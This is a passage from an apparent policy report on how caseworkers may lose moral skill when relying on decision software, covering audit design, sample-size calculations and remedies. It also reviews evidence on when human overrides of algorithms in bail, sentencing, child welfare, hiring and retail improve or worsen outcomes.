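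The Australian National University's project planned an experiment that would have come closer. Participants would make the moral decisions in a task themselves, or have a system make some or all of them, and then get an opportunity to cheat. It is unclear whether the team ran this experiment. The section on moral deskilling in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* cites later work by Lazar, the project's director, but mentions no such result. The only empirical study the section describes is a classroom quasi-experiment, which found a modest effect.

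Even a positive result would have been hard to interpret. If people cheat more after a machine has made decisions for them, they may have become worse at moral judgement, or they may just feel less responsible for a while. A test of moral skill would need cases where a well-meaning person can go wrong by overlooking something.

### Four explanations for one decision

Suppose a program recommends that an agency reclaim €1,800 from a man who reported a change of income too late. On the third page of his letter, he mentions that he was caring for his dying sister at the time. Four caseworkers receive copies of the file. They all accept the recommendation for different reasons, but the log records the same decision each time.

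| Caseworker | What happened | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, 15 years in the job | She used to find such sentences. She now skims the letters and misses this one. | Lost skill |
| Bram, hired last year | He has never decided a case without a recommendation. He reads the sentence and doesn't see why it matters. | Skill never acquired |
| Carla | She sees that the man deserves a waiver, but the program offers no way to grant one. | Skill present but not permitted |
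| Dirk | He sees it too, and could grant the waiver with one click. He no longer cares enough to do so. | Willingness lost |

Only Anna and Bram are cases of moral deskilling. Even for them, the agency would have to show that the program was the cause, since Anna might have narrowed in the way Zacka describes. Carla is in the situation Hovd has in mind, and Dirk has the skill but lacks what Vallor would call virtue. An auditor who counted all of them as deskilled would send Carla on an ethics course she doesn't need.

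Permission has to exist in practice. If Carla's program offered a waiver but her manager punished anyone who granted one, she would still have the skill but would not be free to use it. Dirk, by contrast, would accept the recommendation even if nobody checked.

Loss of confidence is harder to classify. Buijsman and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI may come to know less and also to distrust their own judgement. Suppose a fifth caseworker, Eva, notices the sister and thinks the man should keep the money, but then decides that the program must be right. She still has her moral skill, and unlike Dirk she still cares about the man, but she no longer trusts her judgement enough to act on it. She might recover sooner than Anna, because she mainly needs to find out how often her first view was right.

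A worker who fits one explanation can also come to fit another. If Carla goes ten years with no way to grant waivers, she may stop reading to the third page, as Anna did, or stop caring, as Dirk did. By the time the agency restores the waiver, she may have retired, and everyone else who could have shown Bram what to look for may have left too.

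## Auditing for moral deskilling and restoring practice

No organisation appears to have published an audit that tests whether its staff are losing moral skill to an automated system. Among the nearest tools, *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, lists eight measures against over-reliance and deskilling. One is to review periodically how much staff rely on the system, but none tests how well they judge without it. Another tool, *Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025), gives auditors questions about how a machine-learning system affects its users' autonomy, but the answers describe the system and don't measure the users' skill.

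An agency that wants to audit for moral deskilling has to combine methods that others have tried separately, mostly in medicine and aviation and mostly without AI.

| Part | Who has tried it | What they did not test |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether professionals notice and act on a person's circumstances | American veterans' medical centres | The effect of an automated system |
| Test cases that look real | American clinics, with actors as patients | The effect of an automated system |
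| Comparing unaided work before and after a system arrives | Colonoscopy researchers in Poland and Norway | Moral skill |
| Questionnaires on ethical sensitivity | Researchers studying nurses and teachers | Whether scores fall when skill does |
| Regular practice without automation | Airlines | Moral skill |
| Moral exercises for overseers | A company, a research workshop and a university course | Whether participants judged better afterwards |

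### An audit of attention in veterans' clinics

The best-tested part comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program*, Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) looked for contextual errors, which are care plans that fit the medical evidence but not the patient's life. A doctor makes one if she raises the insulin dose of a man who has stopped taking insulin because he can't afford it. Her notes will look sensible, because a higher dose is a normal response to poorly controlled diabetes, and they won't mention the money because she never asked. A caseworker's file can look just as sensible when she has missed the sentence about a dying sister.

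To find such errors, patients at six medical centres carried audio recorders into 4,496 appointments with 666 clinicians between 2017 and 2019. Trained coders checked each recording, together with the medical record, for four things:

1. a red flag, meaning a sign that the patient is struggling, such as missed appointments;
2. a question from the clinician about it;
3. the circumstance behind it, such as thieves taking his medicines from the entrance to his building;
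4. a care plan that deals with the circumstance, such as sending the medicines to the hospital pharmacy.

Clinicians asked about 55% of the red flags. Four centres new to the programme collected recordings for seven months without giving clinicians feedback. They then introduced feedback in stages, in an order the researchers had randomised. Before receiving feedback, clinicians across the centres dealt with 67% of the circumstances that came up, and afterwards they dealt with 72%.

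### The procedure

An agency that reclaims overpaid benefits could adapt this method before it installs a program to recommend which debts to enforce. It should start by naming the moral skills the job needs, in terms more specific than "empathy," so that an auditor can test them. For example, an auditor can test whether a caseworker notices that a letter explains a late report, phones when the explanation is unclear, weighs it against fairness to people who reported on time, and proposes a waiver if the reason is good enough.

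Staff can help with this list by describing cases they remember. In the interviews behind *On paper it was a surgical success*, medical specialists recounted 25 cases in which they had taken a patient's circumstances into account, and nine in which they realised afterwards that they hadn't. In the successful cases, the clue most often lay in something the patient said, commonly an objection to the proposed treatment. Caseworkers could work out in the same way which clues matter in their own files. *Deskilling dilemma*, an article on AI in medicine, warns that clinicians may also get worse at taking a patient's history and at conveying information sensitively. A test on paper files cannot reveal that, so an agency whose staff talk to claimants should also record some conversations, with the claimants' consent. (In the veterans' clinics, clinicians behaved much the same whether or not the patient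 showed them the recorder.)

The agency should then measure a baseline over several months before it introduces the program. If the program is already running, the agency can compare its staff with staff at an office that doesn't use it, but it won't know whether the two offices differed beforehand.

After introducing the program, the agency has caseworkers decide a random sample of incoming cases without seeing the program's output, perhaps every six months. Suppose caseworkers noticed the relevant facts in 80% of files at baseline. Two years later, they notice them in 62% of files with the program, but still in 79% of unaided cases. They have come to rely on the program but have kept their skill. If the unaided figure had instead fallen to 70%, they might have lost some of it. A second caseworker should compare each unaided decision with the program's output before the decision takes effect,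 so that mistakes made during the test don't harm claimants.

Real files don't come with a list of the morally relevant facts, so the agency adds vignettes, short written cases containing a morally relevant fact that the program ignores. In one, a woman reported her new wages two months late, and page two of her letter says that she had fled to a women's shelter while her post went to the old address. A second version replaces the shelter with a move to a bigger flat. Each caseworker gets one version at random. If 75% propose a waiver for the first woman and 25% for the second, the shelter changed about half of the decisions. Some vignettes should contain no exception, or staff will learn to hunt for one. Unlike with seeded cases, caseworkers know that vignettes are invented, so the agency doesn't have to stage phone calls with claimants.

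For each vignette, the caseworker writes down what matters in the file, what she would decide if it were up to her, and what she would do in the office. The answers help show why each of the four caseworkers accepted the recommendation to reclaim €1,800. Anna has lost the skill and fails at the first question. Bram never acquired it, so he may mention the shelter but be unable to say why it matters. Carla, whose program offers no waiver, gives different answers to the last two questions. Dirk no longer cares, but he may answer perfectly and still accept bad recommendations at work, so the agency also has to compare the answers with the override log.

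A mixed panel scores the answers. It could include a caseworker from another office, a lawyer who handles appeals, and an adviser who represents claimants. Panel members should not know an answer's author, office or year. They should score the old and new answers in one shuffled batch. Otherwise, a panel that has become stricter since the baseline would find a decline that never happened.

The agency also needs a comparison group that doesn't use the program. It can create one by installing the program in a random half of its offices first and in the rest a year or two later. The comparison ends once every office has the program, so the agency may miss slow effects unless some offices wait longer.

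Finally, the agency reports results for groups rather than individuals, because fear of individual monitoring could lead people to avoid unaided work and lose the skill the audit is supposed to measure. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports comments that pilots avoid flying by hand because any deviation might show up in the flight data, and "they don't want to show up as being the bad guys."

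### What the instruments can measure

Questionnaires on moral sensitivity are poorly suited to auditing for deskilling, although they are cheap and widely available. *The psychometric properties of instruments measuring ethical sensitivity in nursing* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 29 studies of 11 instruments. The most common, the Moral Sensitivity Questionnaire, originally asked people how far they agreed with 30 statements. Nearly all the evidence on reliability was inconclusive. An audit for deskilling depends on responsiveness, meaning that a score changes when the thing it measures changes, but none of the studies tested this. *Psychometric properties of instruments assessing the ethics of teaching* rated responsiveness inadequate for all six instruments it covered. Self-reports have a further problem, because a caseworker who has stopped noticing moral problems has no way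 of knowing how many she misses.

Tests of moral reasoning are more demanding. The best known is the psychologist James Rest's Defining Issues Test, in which people read a dilemma, then rate and rank a list of considerations by importance. Researchers have used it for decades, and scores tend to rise with education. But the test supplies considerations that a caseworker would have to find herself. Anna might rank "the claimant was caring for a dying relative" first on the test, yet miss that fact in a real case because she didn't read as far as page three of the letter.

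Scoring people by their agreement with an expert panel tests something closer to the job. Medical schools use a version of this to test clinical reasoning, giving an answer more credit if more experts chose it. Lineberry and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that examinees could raise their scores by avoiding the ends of the answer scale, which has little to do with good judgement. The panel members also have to agree with one another more often than they would by chance. The coders in the veterans' clinics used a method with 85% agreement on whether a plan dealt with the patient's circumstances. If about 70% of plans do, two coders guessing at that rate would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The method's agreement is then 27 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 42, or 64%. That is a respectable result, but an agency should do the same calculation for its own panel before trusting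 it.

The best-supported measure is the share of exceptions that people notice and act on. Weiner and colleagues checked patients' records four to six months after their appointments, using a coder who didn't know how the appointments had gone. The original problem had improved in 73% of cases where the plan dealt with the patient's circumstances and in 46% where it didn't. The study did not assign plans at random, so some of the difference may come from patients who were easier to treat. Still, the measure is associated with patients' outcomes, and it changed when clinicians got feedback. However, it doesn't separate skill from time and willingness, because a clinician who notices a problem but is too rushed to pursue it gets the same score as one who misses it.

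Written reasons can show why a fact mattered to someone, but little evidence supports using them to measure skill, and they favour fluent writers. Ordinary records are also unreliable. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* describes studies in which actors posing as patients visited doctors, and cites a finding that nearly a third of the physical examination steps recorded in the notes never took place. An agency can limit these problems by having caseworkers write their reasons under test conditions, without an AI assistant. The panel then answers a few yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it names the relevant fact and whether it considers the other side.

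An agency that has the resources for only one measure should count the exceptions that staff notice in vignettes and in cases they decide without the system's help. It can use their written reasons to interpret the count.

### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose caseworkers notice 80% of exceptions at baseline and the agency wants to detect a fall to 70%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of cases it needs in each round is:

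n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.7, this gives 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290 cases in each round, counting only those that contain an exception.

A comparison group makes the audit more convincing but requires many more cases. The agency has to subtract one group's change from the other's, and the uncertainty in all four figures adds up. If the comparison group stays at 80%, the agency needs about 540 cases per group in each round, or roughly 2,160 altogether.

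The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, which they aren't if a few people decide them all. One careful caseworker who decides 30 files tells the agency a lot about herself and less about her office. To allow for this, the agency multiplies the total by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of cases per person, and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between people. If each person decides ten cases and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the agency needs about 550 cases from 55 people. Weiner and colleagues planned for 408 suitable recordings per site to detect a change from 45% to 65%, more than twice what the simple formula gives for two rounds. Vignettes cause a similar problem, because if 29 people all read the same ten vignettes, the audit tests them on only ten facts.

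In a small office with ρ at 0.1, twelve caseworkers can never provide more information than 120 independent cases, however many files they decide. Testing the same twelve people in both rounds helps, because the stable differences between them cancel out. About 24 cases each per round might then be enough, but the result would apply only to those twelve. If the office can spare only 50 cases a round, it can reliably detect only a fall from 80% to about 55% or lower, which claimants will probably have noticed already. Small offices should pool their results with others. Caseworkers can also read the missed cases together, without statistics, and discuss any patterns, such as five colleagues overlooking the same kind of sentence.

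Like catch rates, the figures are too noisy for judging individuals. If a caseworker still notices 80% of exceptions, as she always has, and the agency tests her on 20, she has about a one-in-five chance of scoring 70% or less through bad luck. In an office of 50 such caseworkers, around ten would appear to have got worse. A colleague who really has fallen to 70% has nearly a one-in-four chance of scoring 80% or more.

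### How the results can mislead

A change in claimants' letters can lower the share of exceptions that caseworkers notice, even if the caseworkers are as skilled as before. Suppose they notice 90% of exceptions mentioned at the start of a letter and 60% of those further down. If two thirds of the exceptions are at the start, the overall rate is 80%. If a new form then pushes most explanations to the back page, so that only one third of the exceptions are at the start, the rate drops to 70%, the same fall the agency was looking for. The agency can avoid mistaking this drop for deskilling by calculating the rates for both rounds with the same mix of easy and hard cases. Vignettes also help, because the agency controls what is in them.

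Staff turnover can have the same effect. Suppose an office has 30 experienced caseworkers who notice 84% of exceptions and ten new ones who notice 68%, for an average of 80%. If beginners replace 15 of the experienced caseworkers, the average falls to 74%, even though no individual's skill has declined. The agency should therefore track the people who stay as one group and compare newcomers with earlier newcomers at the same length of service. If this year's recruits do worse after twelve months than recruits did before the program, they may be failing to acquire the skill.

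A new policy can change what caseworkers write. If headquarters announces that family illness no longer justifies a waiver, caseworkers may stop mentioning sick relatives in their answers. Auditors can reduce this problem by asking separately what matters in the file and what the caseworker would decide. This doesn't remove the problem, because people tend to stop looking for facts they cannot use. Offices in the comparison group should therefore have the same policy.

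Scores can also rise without any improvement in skill. A manager who wants a good result might hand out a checklist that says "look for illness on page two". *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance for airlines from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, warns that many of the exercises pilots must fly by hand are well known and repetitive, and may not measure skill outside those exercises. It also recommends unexpected tasks, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without the usual automatic aids. An agency should likewise write new vignettes for every round, using kinds of facts that no earlier round contained. It should also randomise which vignettes appear in which round, because a harder set in one round would look like a loss of skill.

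The most awkward source of error is the panel. If its members share the office's blind spots, as colleagues of the Dutch grants officials would have done, everyone will score well. Bringing in outsiders helps, particularly people who have been claimants themselves. Before using the panel to judge anyone, the agency can also test it by giving it some answers twice, with only the claimant's sex or nationality changed. If the scores change too, those details may be biasing the panel.

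### Remedies and their evidence

#### Unaided practice

People in aviation have thought longest about how to keep a skill that a machine usually replaces. In *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, the ethicist Brian Patrick Green (not the Ben Green who criticises oversight policies) holds up pilots as a model because they leave the uneventful parts of a flight to the autopilot and do takeoffs and landings themselves. But the FAA thinks that flying by hand only at those times, as pilots usually do, may leave them less proficient than they need to be when they suddenly have to take control. Accident and incident reports also link errors in manual flying during unusual events to weak cognitive skills, such as assessing a situation and deciding what to do. Casework depends on these skills too, which makes the comparison with pilots closer than it may first appear.

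The FAA therefore encourages airlines to let pilots occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and possibly entire flights. The captain decides when, based on weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. The non-binding guidance advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. EASA (2013), the European regulator, also encourages manual flying in training and, when feasible, on ordinary flights, but wants the conditions for it carefully assessed. This advice rests on studies of accidents and incidents, which give good reason to think that lack of practice is dangerous but don't show how much practice is needed to prevent the danger.

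A benefits agency should copy the principle but assign unaided cases at random, because if caseworkers choose their own, those who need the practice most may avoid it. One commenter in Halldale's survey said that less experienced pilots practise manual flying less than experienced ones, and asked how they would ever gain the experience. Random assignment also gives the audit its sample. Caseworkers should be able to postpone an unaided case on a bad day. Since nobody knows the right number of cases, the agency can start with something like one in twenty and adjust it after each audit.

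The practice should also cover every part of the job. Wood and Rebera worry that people will always delegate the same narrow task first, because handing it over frees up the most attention, and will then lose that skill. They see no sure way to prevent this but hope that self-reflection will help people notice their own decline. That will be hard for someone whose attention has declined. If the program always summarises the letters, unaided work has to include reading some of them in full.

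#### Simulated cases and case conferences

Simulated cases let people practise rare situations without harming anyone, but Vallor objects that nothing is at stake in them. Actors who visit American doctors while posing as patients partly solve this problem, because the doctors believe the patients are real. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* reports that in 400 such visits, doctors who overlooked clues about a patient's circumstances were more likely to order unnecessary tests and treatments. The visits are therefore a good way to expose inattention, but whether doctors learn from them depends on the feedback they get afterwards.

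Case conferences have the strongest evidence of any remedy here. In the veterans' clinics, a respected colleague, usually a family doctor, presented about a month's worth of anonymised cases at an existing meeting. Each slide gave the red flag, the question if there was one, the circumstance and the plan. Staff also received a case by email each week. A later, more intensive version included nurses and pharmacists, and its slides showed what had happened to the patient. Clinicians in this version were more likely to address the circumstances that came up than those in the basic one (adjusted odds ratio 1.9). The study can't separate the effect of the meetings from that of the emails or the optional exercises, and clinicians may have changed partly because they knew they were being recorded. An agency could still copy nearly all of the programme, and telling caseworkers what happened to the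 families they refused might help them even more than learning about patients' outcomes helped the doctors.

#### Protected entry-level work

Natali (2025) distinguishes deskilling from upskilling inhibition, in which trainees who rely on AI never get the chance to develop a skill. Unaided refresher cases won't help recruits who never developed the skill. The agency can instead set aside some ordinary cases, including easy ones, for new caseworkers to decide without the program during their first year and discuss with a senior colleague.

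No one seems to have tested this in a trial. It is plausible, though, because programmers and school pupils learned less with an AI assistant in experiments, while a chatbot that gave hints and withheld answers did little harm. An agency might therefore let recruits use the program after they have recorded their own view. It should start soon, because the plan depends on senior colleagues who learned the job before the program was introduced.

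#### Moral exercises

Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, tried a more reflective kind of practice with 48 people in 2024: 13 employees of an Italian digital services company, 20 people at a research workshop and 15 students. Each group considered an AI tool, such as a virtual assistant the company was developing. Working alone, participants wrote down what worried them and chose one recommendation. They then sat in a circle and read their texts aloud without commentary while the others took notes. Everyone picked a recommendation from someone else's list. At the company, where the session lasted half a day, small groups also agreed on a ranking and included unusual views that a simple count would have hidden.

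The employees liked the exercise, rating it 4.2 out of 5 on average for stimulating ethical reflection. All of them gave the top score to the statement that practising moral abilities is useful in their profession. The company used the results in developing its assistant. The workshop participants tended to resort to stock phrases such as "human in the loop", perhaps because the invented scenario had little to do with their own lives.

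None of this shows that anyone's judgement improved. Crafa and Scantamburlo relied on feedback and their own observations as moderators, did not test participants before and after, and acknowledge that the effect on people is hard to measure. Discussing the risks of a tool, as the participants did, is also different from deciding about a person, as an overseer must. An agency that wants to use the exercises should replace the scenario with a real, anonymised letter and have staff read out what they noticed in it. It should also consider who sits in the circle, since some of the company's employees were uneasy about having their superiors present.

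#### Matching the remedy to the finding

| Finding | Likely explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced staff miss facts in unaided cases that they used to notice, and the comparison group doesn't | Lost skill | Regular unaided cases, followed by case conferences |
| Recruits do worse than earlier recruits did at the same stage | Skill never acquired | Protected entry-level work with a senior colleague |
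| Staff do well in vignettes but have no way to act on what they notice | Skill present but not permitted | A change to the program, the rules or the targets |
| Staff do well in vignettes and could act, but don't | Willingness lost | Less pressure of work and news of what happened to claimants; perhaps moral exercises |
| Staff start with a sound view and drop it when they see the output | Confidence lost | Private feedback on how often their first view was right |
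| The comparison group declines just as much | Something other than the program | A search for the common cause, such as heavier caseloads |

Prompts that make people reconsider an output could also help with lost confidence, as long as they present evidence against that output. But they may make lost skill worse. If the program points out the sentence about the shelter every time, caseworkers will make better decisions while the prompts last but get no practice finding such sentences themselves.

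The agency should treat each remedy as another experiment. If it starts case conferences in half its offices and waits six months before starting them in the rest, the next round of the audit will also show whether the conferences work.

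## What discretion costs in errors, time and money

When an agency lets its staff override a program, they make some wrong overrides and spend hours looking for errors. The agency can roughly estimate both losses, and the estimate often depends more on how much harm each kind of mistake does than on how many mistakes people make.

### The break-even rule

Let R be the loss that a right override avoids, W the loss that a wrong override adds, and p the override precision. An average override then avoids p × R and adds (1 − p) × W, so overriding pays when:

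p > W ÷ (R + W)

If both losses are equal, the threshold is one half. If R is four times W, it is one fifth.

Staff at Office B were right in only 15 of their 60 overrides of the heating program. Suppose that the program had recommended refusing all 1,000 applications, that a wrongly refused family loses €800, and that a wrongly granted payment costs the agency €200. The 15 correct overrides would have avoided €12,000 in losses, and the 45 wrong ones would have added €9,000. The staff would have made 30 more errors than the program alone but reduced total losses by €3,000.

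The losses are reversed when the system recommends a grant. An official who rightly changes a grant to a refusal saves €200, but a wrong change costs a family €800, so the threshold rises to 80%. Even Office A, with a precision of 75%, would do more harm than good by overriding grants. An agency with these losses should give its staff more freedom to override refusals than to override grants.

Overrides can be worthwhile as a group even if some of them do more harm than good. For example, officials in Office A might feel sure of 40 overrides and get 38 right, then make another 20 on hunches and get seven right. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the 60 overrides are worthwhile overall, even though the hunches created 13 errors and corrected only seven. An official should therefore apply the threshold to each case and override only if the chance that the program is wrong exceeds it.

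Staff also spend time on the cases where they end up agreeing. Six minutes on each of 1,000 cases is 100 hours, which costs €4,000 at €40 an hour. That turns Office B's gain of €3,000 into a loss of €1,000. Office A gains €33,000 before counting time, so its officials could spend nearly 50 minutes on each case before the reviews cost more than they achieved. If T is the total cost of review divided by the number of overrides, the rule becomes:

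p > (W + T) ÷ (R + W)

In Office B, T is about €67 and the threshold is 27%, just above the office's precision of 25%. Review also delays decisions. An official working alone would take two and a half weeks to work those 100 hours, and a family at the end of her queue has no heating money in the meantime.

The values of R and W are moral choices as much as measurements. An agency that counts only its own money will set R to zero when a family is wrongly refused. The threshold is then 100%, so no override in the family's favour can produce a net benefit by the agency's accounting.

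### Bail judges

The most detailed evidence on override quality comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of 37,855 cases in which 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city decided whether to release a defendant before trial. The law allowed the judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. For each defendant, they received two risk scores, a recommendation, and some facts the algorithm ignored, such as signs of mental illness. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

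Grading these overrides is difficult because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random:

1. They took all defendants at or below a certain risk score and plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of these defendants the judge released.
2. They extended the line through these points to a release rate of 100%. This gave the misconduct rate to expect if everyone in the group had gone free, which is what would happen if the algorithm released people up to that score.
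3. They repeated this for other scores, and compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate.

The last step removes the need to assign values to R and W, because the judge and the algorithm release the same number of people and differ only in whom they release.

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. Among the defendants whom the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the city had released everybody. Releasing everybody would still have raised the total from about 13 to 15 in every 100 defendants. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automatic decisions at the same release rates would have prevented about 300 offences a year, saving society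 $2.8 million. The 90% figure also appears in their 2025 article in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for similar defendants, but they seem to have made better use of the facts it ignored. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Years of experience made no measurable difference.

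These results count against the assumption that human review automatically improves predictions. But the judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which tended to last less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. A caseworker who phones a claimant can learn things that no report contains. The study is therefore better evidence about quick review on paper than about review by someone who has half an hour to call and ask questions.

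### Sentencing in Virginia

It is harder to say which overrides are wrong in sentencing than in bail, because the bail judges had one lawful aim, while sentencing judges must also consider how much blame the offender deserves. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, examined a risk score that Virginia introduced in July 2002 for people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud. The state wanted to keep a quarter of its nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. If an offender's score fell below a cutoff, a ticked box on the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative punishment, which the judge could reject.

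Offenders just below the cutoff were nearly identical to those just above it, apart from the recommendation, but they were six percentage points less likely to be locked up and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So judges paid attention to the score. To find its overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible offenders before and after July 2002 with offenders whom the policy did not cover. Incarceration did not change, and there was no robust fall in reoffending. Judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for an alternative punishment, and appeared to use the score less over time.

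The treatment of young offenders explains part of this. Youth counts heavily towards a high risk score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for mercy. After the state introduced the score, the likelihood of going to jail or prison rose by four percentage points for young offenders relative to older ones. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points. Many people would consider the judges' leniency towards a 19-year-old just, but an auditor who counted only new crimes would record it as an error.

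Stevenson and Doleac (2024) concluded in the published version that strict adherence to the program's advice would have reduced incarceration in Virginia but lengthened young people's sentences. Discretion protected young people from the program's harsher treatment, but it also sent some low-risk offenders to prison against the program's advice. Nobody can use the break-even rule to judge whether that was a good exchange without first deciding how much a year of a teenager's life is worth compared with a year of an older person's.

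### Child welfare, hiring and shop stock

Evidence from the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County is more favourable to human review. Staff deciding which reports to investigate see what the caller said, hundreds of items of administrative data about the family, and a score calculated from those data. For a time, the software miscalculated some inputs about families' earlier contact with child welfare, so it displayed wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues compared these with the scores it should have displayed and reported that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

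According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), the staff could do this because they had access to the correct family history in the county's data systems. They also used their experience and outside information to select cases with misleadingly low scores. The study shows that people can notice a faulty output without a warning, provided they can see the information behind it. It doesn't show that the overrides were worthwhile overall, because staff who caught some errors may have made others.

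*Discretion in Hiring* (Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, 2018) examines 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire against its advice. After that, new employees stayed about 15% longer. But managers who made more exceptions, for instance by hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available, ended up with employees who left sooner. If the managers had mostly been acting on good private information, the people they hired as exceptions should have stayed at least as long.

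Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car-parts retailer whose software recommended which products to stock. When merchants could override it, profitability fell by just under 6% on average. But overrides increased profits for products whose sales were still growing, where software can predict relatively little from past sales. The losses came from established products. A company with results like these could let its merchants decide about new products and leave the rest to the software.

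### Why the results differ

People do best when they have relevant information that the system lacks. The hotline staff had the correct family history, and the merchants probably knew things about new products that the sales data did not yet show. Angelova and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and others in which an algorithm's predictions improved radiologists' average accuracy only when the radiologists also received contextual information about the patient. But extra information is not enough. All the bail judges received the same kind of report, and most would have done better to ignore the facts that the algorithm left out.

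Lack of feedback may explain why the judges and managers didn't learn. Bail judges never find out whether a detained defendant would have behaved well, and hiring managers seldom find out how the applicants they rejected would have done. Angelova and colleagues found that judges' performance in the first half of the period correlated with their performance in the second half at 0.64, so the weaker judges evidently did not catch up with practice. But none of these studies varied the feedback people received, so this explanation remains a guess.

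A more accurate system can also make good reviewers look worse. When the program was wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, officials in Office A caught 45 errors and wrongly overrode 15 correct outputs. If an improved program makes only ten errors and the officials are as skilled and cautious as before, they will catch nine and wrongly override about 16 correct outputs. Their precision falls from 75% to 37%. At €800 saved per caught error and €200 lost per wrong override, their overrides are worth about €4,000, the same as the cost of their time. An agency therefore has to repeat the calculation when it updates its software, because a review that was clearly worthwhile last year may now barely cover its cost.

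Laboratory research fits this pattern. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Compared with the better of the two, the combination did worse when that was the AI and better when it was the person. Losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, while results were more favourable in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image.

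The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI systems have become much more capable since. If the pattern holds, people will now lower accuracy in more decision tasks than before. But most of the experiments used a simple arrangement in which the AI advises and a person decides, and newer research suggests that other arrangements work better. In the Swedish MASAI trial, nearly 106,000 women had mammograms. Software assigned most of the scans in the AI group to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, while two radiologists read every scan in the other group. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists detected 29% more cancers in the AI group with 44% fewer readings and a similar rate of false alarms. The software saved time mainly by selecting which scans a second radiologist should read.

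*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges often override the algorithm and that some outperform it, but notes that high-quality studies are scarce. Results from even a good trial can be hard to apply elsewhere. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, points out that staff may rely on a tool less once it raises more false alarms, so its effect can change after the trial ends. It recommends randomly assigning advisers to students and recording what they do with each recommendation, so that researchers can separate the advisers' contribution from the tool's.

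### Unequal treatment

Overrides can widen or narrow the gaps between groups. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the risk score changed the statewide racial gap in sentences, although they could not rule out a moderate increase. But the gap grew in the courts that responded most to the score, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges, when using their discretion, were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants with the same score.

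In the bail study, roughly a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm when they overrode it. Angelova and colleagues compared white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, so a difference in underlying risk cannot explain the gaps. The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, perhaps because both depend on attending to a defendant's circumstances, so an agency doesn't always have to choose between accuracy and fairness.

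In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that if hotline staff in Allegheny County had followed the algorithm's score alone, the gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children would have been 20%. The staff's decisions reduced it to 9%. In interviews, the staff said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for the score's weaknesses. The smaller gap is a counterexample to the idea that discretion always makes unequal treatment worse, but it doesn't prove that the staff made better decisions, because it doesn't show which children needed an investigation.

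Averages across many places are a poor guide to any one of them. *Man and machine* cites a 2024 review by Viljoen and colleagues of about twenty studies of risk tools, which found little evidence of unequal effects by race or ethnicity. But one office in an agency could easily widen the gap between groups while another narrows it, leaving an average effect close to zero. The agency therefore has to check its own figures for each group.

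### What AB 2575 would have cost

A legal right to override also requires forms, inspectors and hearings. California's AB 2575, the vetoed bill that would have protected health workers from retaliation, is one of the few such proposals with published cost estimates. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026) compiled the first estimates in May, and Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575: Rage against the machine* (2026) reports later figures from a Senate committee analysis of 31 July.

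| Who would pay | Estimate | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
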